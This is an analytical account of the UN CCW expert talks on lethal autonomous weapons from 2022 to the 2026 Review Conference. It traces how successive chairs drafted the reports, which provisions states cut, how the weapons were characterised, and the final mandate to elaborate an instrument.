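Flavio Soares Damico of Brazil opened his first session on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The group could not adopt an agenda that week, so he held the meetings of 9 to 11 March informally and added six days of informal meetings between April and June. The group adopted its agenda on 25 July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The informal meetings kept the discussion going, but states formally debated the substance only on 25 and 26 July and spent the rest of the week on the report.

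Acheson wrote in *Road to nowhere* (2022) that Damico's original draft covered the kinds of control autonomous weapons need and how to achieve them. A few states refused to accept those passages. Damico met delegations one by one throughout the last Friday, and after five o'clock the group considered a much shorter text.

By then the interpreters had left and the meeting had changed rooms. Russia argued that the session was now informal and that NGOs had to leave. Eleven delegations, including Pakistan and the United States, spoke up for the NGOs, and Damico let them stay. He had to give way on the content of the report.

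The adopted conclusions listed the types of proposal states had discussed. They also recorded that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. Acheson called the report "hollowed out" and said that states had simply renewed the mandate. One changed word mattered slightly, because the group would now "intensify" its consideration of proposals. In November the parties again gave the group only ten days, although some had wanted 20, as Stop Killer Robots reported.

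### What the 2023 report lost

By March 2023 the two-tier approach had wide support, but Article 36's *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* warned that the label could "mask wide differences". Palestine's version would prohibit weapons that target people. A paper led by the United States arguably also had two tiers but did not go nearly as far.

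Damico wrote his own detailed draft of the United Nations' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), dated 6 May, nine days before the final session. The table compares this draft with the report that states adopted two weeks later. It takes the adopted limits from the list in Robotic Warfare Blog (2023).

| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
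| Weapons covered | Those that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | No such description |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if the effects of attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled as IHL requires | No use if the weapon is incapable of being used in compliance with IHL |
| Limits | Targets, duration, area and scale, including through self-destruct or self-deactivation | Targets, duration and scope; self-destruct and self-deactivation removed |
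| Operators | Training, and clear procedures for switching functions on or off | Training; procedures removed |
| Intervention | Users must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the system | Removed |
| Predictability | The system must be sufficiently predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Removed |
| Accountability | Systems designed so that responsibility can be traced; incidents reported and investigated | These measures removed |
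| Bias | Measures against bias in the AI and against operators' excessive trust in it | Removed |

The change to the prohibition matters most. Under the draft, a military lawyer could ask whether a commander would be able to anticipate and control what a weapon did, but the adopted sentence has no such test. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, called the adopted wording circular, and it is, because it forbids the use of weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway.

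The ICRC was more positive. It wrote that the group had "set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations" that could form the basis of new rules, although these would have to be more specific. The main gain was that states had now agreed on wording close to a two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and limits the others. Pecsteen had only been able to put that kind of structure in his own summary.

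Most outsiders did not see how the text was shortened. On Friday 19 May Russia again demanded that observers leave, and this time Damico ruled that they must, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The talks continued until about one in the morning.

A Pakistani delegate, who had been attending a GGE for the first time, described that night to the group in March 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). At one or two in the morning, delegates were being asked "Can you live with it?", and they found large chunks of good text hard to accept. "We ended up deleting almost everything from the report," the delegate said. The delegate was recalling events from nearly three years earlier to argue that the group should protect its current draft.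 "Almost everything" is an overstatement, because the prohibition and the limits stayed in, but a comparison of the two texts broadly supports the account. The question also helps to explain the result, because delegations could answer it by naming what they could not accept, without offering anything in return.

### The mandate of November 2023

The parties met again from 15 to 17 November. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reported that Russia objected to observers taking part on the first day, and that the parties negotiated the next mandate behind closed doors. The GGE's new task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, *Chair's summary*, 2024). The group would report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, so the next chair, Robert in den Bosch, had three years to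 work on a single text.

The wording resembles what both chairs had sought. It again included Pecsteen's word "instrument", and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" addressed the American objection of 2021. Damico had asked in a draft for "a single set of measures", and the parties settled on "a set of elements".

Campaigners thought states had given up too much to reach consensus. Stop Killer Robots complained that in May all states had "eventually agreed to a position offered by the most regressive States in the room". The complaint was mainly about governments, but it also applies to the chairs, who decided when to stop defending a passage and cut it. The case for Damico is that agreed text counts for more than a better text that only the chair supports. Under its mandate, the GGE had to build on its own "recommendations and conclusions", which included the 2023 report but not Pecsteen's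 summary.

It is less clear that the short report made the stronger mandate possible. Pecsteen's failure in 2021 had also led to a new mandate within two weeks, while the thin report of 2022 changed little more than a word of the mandate. On 1 November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly had also approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by majority vote, which gave governments that preferred the CCW a new reason to show that it could produce results. The 2023 report probably made the new mandate easier to accept, but it was not the only cause.

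Damico was probably right to accept the cuts, because the likely alternative was another chair's summary. The way the group made them is harder to defend, because delegations had his draft before the session began but, according to the Pakistani delegate, deleted most of it in the middle of the night.

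## In den Bosch: the rolling text and the 2026 report (2024–2026)

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, had a three-year mandate, which gave him more time than any earlier chair of the GGE. Damico had finished his last draft only days before the final session, whereas In den Bosch gave the group a draft in his first year and revised it until the final week of the mandate.

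In September 2026 he described the process to the Preparatory Committee for the Seventh Review Conference. The group had met formally for 30 days, ten in each year. At the second session of 2024 he proposed the rolling text, which he had assembled from the proposals states made at the first session and from the GGE's earlier work. He said it helped delegates move "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration", according to the United Nations transcript. (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, and they garble some words and many names.)

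### A text in boxes

The rolling text consisted of "boxes", each on a different element of a possible instrument, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) explained. Box I described the weapons. In den Bosch could therefore rewrite one disputed part overnight and leave the others alone, and he often did. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists new versions of Boxes I and II on 5 March, Box III on 6 March and the whole text on 12 May. In September he revised Box I on two successive days. He also wrote a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase whose meaning delegations were disputing.

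The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under this rule, a government could provisionally accept a paragraph on accountability without giving up its leverage over the definition. But governments could also reopen any paragraph on the last night. Gill had done nearly the opposite in 2018, when he secured agreement on ten principles and left the harder questions for later.

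In den Bosch met delegations one by one between sessions and convened informal consultations for all the parties. He held separate consultations for observers, a category that includes campaigners and states outside the CCW. At an online meeting on 28 January 2026, he went through his latest changes with observers (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). This kept NGOs informed while Russia still objected to their role. When the final session opened, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that NGOs would not "politicise" the work or accuse any state. In den Bosch took note of the remark, said he wanted a technical debate, and moved on.

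By September 2025, 42 countries thought the text was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil read out their joint statement, which called it a "sufficient basis for negotiations" although it was still "a work in progress" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later the number had passed 70. According to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of these were CCW parties, just over half of the 128. Such a majority would be enough to carry a vote in the General Assembly, but not to decide the matter in the CCW.

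### What counts as a LAWS

Gill had postponed the definition, but in den Bosch made it the first item in his text. He called it a "working characterization", which suggests a description for use in the talks rather than a legal definition.

The wording changed several times. In November 2024 it referred to an "integrated combination" of parts. By December 2025 it referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A 2026 draft quoted by Sari (2026) applied "functionally integrated" only to the technological components. The adopted version drops the phrase and describes weapons and components "operating together". It adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

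Aurel Sari, who also wrote *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), thought the loss of "functionally integrated" was important. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally part of the weapon. In den Bosch had told delegations on 31 August that the new formula "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoided terms that they understood differently. Sari doubted that the meaning was the same. In a network of sensors and launchers, different sensors may find the target from one attack to the next, and almost any of them is *capable* of contributing. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

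Sari's reading of the words is persuasive. But the looser wording covers more equipment, so a government could not easily use it to exclude a weapon. The risk is that governments will disagree about what counts as part of a system.

The reference to loss of life looks like a concession to the states that wanted the talks to cover only lethal systems, as India, Israel and Russia had insisted in 2021. On the last Friday, In den Bosch limited its effect by putting the paragraph on the screen and reading out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. It does not matter what a system was designed for, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it matter. On this reading, a drone built to destroy radars is covered if it can also kill people.

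He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a category of target and the system finds the objects itself, it is still a LAWS. The anti-tank round that delegates discussed under Gill, which searches an area and attacks what its sensors detect, would therefore probably count as a LAWS unless its users had already identified the formation in that area.

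This was a skilful use of the chair's position because it let him narrow the ambiguities without reopening the text. No delegation disputed the understandings at that meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. But he gave them orally and on his own authority, so a government that dislikes them can later say it agreed only to the paragraph.

### The plan in March

Just before the March 2026 session, in den Bosch told Reuters that states might act too late if they waited: "We will be overtaken by technological developments." Le Poidevin (2026) reported the interview in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. In den Bosch's remarks were more pointed than Simon-Michel's public remarks in 2014, but he was urging states to finish the task they had given him and did not tell them to adopt a treaty.

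He took the same position in the meeting. On 6 March he said that he would "adhere strictly to the mandate" and did not envisage any recommendations on what should happen after September, which was a matter for the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Russia agreed and added that it would "not be a tragedy" if the group made no recommendations, while Pakistan preferred clear recommendations.

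In den Bosch probably thought that a dispute about a treaty would use up the time left for the substance. In 2021 Pecsteen had asked for a political declaration and a negotiating mandate together, and got neither. In den Bosch was less cautious about the text. He told delegations he would regard it as a failure if the group could report only that it had had a good discussion.

States also had to decide where in the report to put the elements. Austria, Brazil and Pakistan leaned towards an annex, as with the guiding principles, so that the text would stay together. Belgium wanted a format that did not require every delegation to endorse every word, and it warned against a "deleting through consensus spree". Russia wanted the substance in the conclusions, without subsections. In den Bosch put the elements in the conclusions, but in their own subsection.

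### The last week

Before the final session he produced three more documents. On 5 June he issued a rolling text without boxes, and on 7 July a draft report that incorporated it. On 11 August he sent additional suggestions, which he described as material for discussion, not a revision. The parties went through these in three informal meetings that month.

The session opened on Monday 31 August. According to the transcript (United Nations, 2026), In den Bosch asked delegations to deliver on the mandate, "nothing less, but also nothing more". He said they had the room for "only 30 more hours" and their positions were already well known, so there would be no general statements. He limited replies to two minutes and allowed each delegation at most three replies.

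On Thursday morning he circulated a revised draft and explained the changes. The largest was removing the former paragraph 34, which, according to Austria, had covered manufacturing among other issues. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while In den Bosch thought "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He therefore cut the paragraph and said it might return in future negotiations on an instrument.

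This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the group used a third verb, "must", elsewhere. Turkey counted at least six paragraphs with "must" and accepted them on the understanding that they only reflected obligations states already had. Perhaps the former paragraph 34 went beyond existing obligations and would have been dropped whichever verb it used.

He treated another disputed paragraph differently. The August text had included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, four properties that states had struck out of Damico's report in 2023. Some delegations said that these were not agreed terms in IHL and that states interpreted them in different ways. Many others considered the paragraph very important, so in den Bosch kept it and explained what the terms required in this context. He also weakened a duty to understand the system, saying that nobody could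 ensure an understanding. The new wording was to ensure that the system can be understood.

That second idea survived in the adopted report. When In den Bosch summarised the report a week later, he said that its measures against risk were based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. He did not mention the four properties. The requirement resembles one of the tests Moyes had proposed in 2021, whether the user understands the weapon. But the summary did not specify who must have this understanding, and an engineer's understanding would be of little help to a commander under fire.

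Paragraphs 34 to 37 of the new draft, on the human role, went to an informal meeting that evening. Delegations had told him they saw these paragraphs as a package, and he thought "an informal mode is a better venue". Diplomats can test a concession more easily when it does not go on the record, but outsiders cannot tell who asked for which change or what the others got in return.

The first reactions on Thursday, recorded in the United Nations (2026) transcript, were encouraging. Canada, France and South Korea could accept the draft more or less as it stood. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but also "a minimum substantive basis", and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the former paragraph 34. Armenia would have liked the draft to cover the transfer and diversion of the weapons. With a day and a half left,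 the states that wanted strong rules had thus said that they had little more to give up.

On Friday Turkey made its closing statement before the text was final, because it would not be able to do so at the adoption. It was ready to join the consensus, but it did not accept that the text created new obligations or reflected customary law. It said that references to "control and human judgment" set no new standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. In den Bosch thanked the delegation, stopped the clock and asked everyone to come back at 19:30. Stopping the clock lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date. The report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated Friday 4 September, although The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that states agreed overnight.

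### What the report gained and lost

The adopted elements start with the characterisation and confirm that IHL applies. They require control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and set out how people are to exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

This is much more than the 2023 report contained. The wording on the human role also goes beyond the "human-machine interaction" of 2019. The new phrase combines the majority's word, "control", with the American one, "judgment". The word order may matter. Delegations discussed "human judgment and control" in 2025, but in the 2026 version "human" is next to "judgment" alone, so a state could argue that a machine may exercise some of the control.

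Austria told the Preparatory Committee that the result was "quite below our expectations", and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" to a text three years in the making. Austria did not name the delegations, but Løvold (2026) did in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describing both countries as chipping away at a report that ended up "heavily watered-down". Løvold writes for the advocacy group Lex International, which wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the GGE, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria also wanted to move ahead, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

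In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". He acknowledged that it was no delegation's preferred outcome and that each had made difficult concessions, but told the committee that "this is not a loss" and that the work would continue. He thought the report was valuable largely because the group had agreed on it by consensus.

He did fulfil the mandate, which asked for elements adopted by consensus, so that part of his argument is strong. The argument is weaker as an account of how far governments had moved. At the same meeting, Russia welcomed the report but said its position was unchanged. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. The long preparation gave delegations time to study the text, which they had lacked in 2023, but it did not prevent late demands for cuts. Because a rule left everything open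 until the end, a state willing to go without a report had the most to gain by waiting.

The report also recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus on "possible modalities" for the group's future work. In den Bosch had planned no recommendation on future work, but this was only a small departure from his plan because the report does not indicate what the Conference should decide.

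### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November, with Julien Thöni of Switzerland as president. Elmer Schialer of Peru chaired Main Committee II, which dealt with LAWS and with proposals for new protocols. In September he had invited in den Bosch to present the report to the committee and promised to consult delegations and regional groups before the conference. The committee had to settle whether states would now negotiate, a question the GGE had left open.

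Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try for one year, according to Løvold. At the conference's midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

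Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term few seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

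The experts now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The agreement leaves open whether the measures will be binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed on opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would have to pursue it elsewhere.

That may be right, since any party can still block the instrument itself. But the mandate is somewhat stronger than Løvold's word "non-committal" suggests. The 2021 conference told the group to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 the parties asked for "elements of an instrument". The group must now write the instrument, and it has a characterisation and a set of elements that every party has accepted at least once. Russia also resisted one verb, which suggests that it expected the wording to matter.

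In den Bosch had already described himself in September as the "outgoing Chair", so someone else will probably lead the drafting when the group resumes work.
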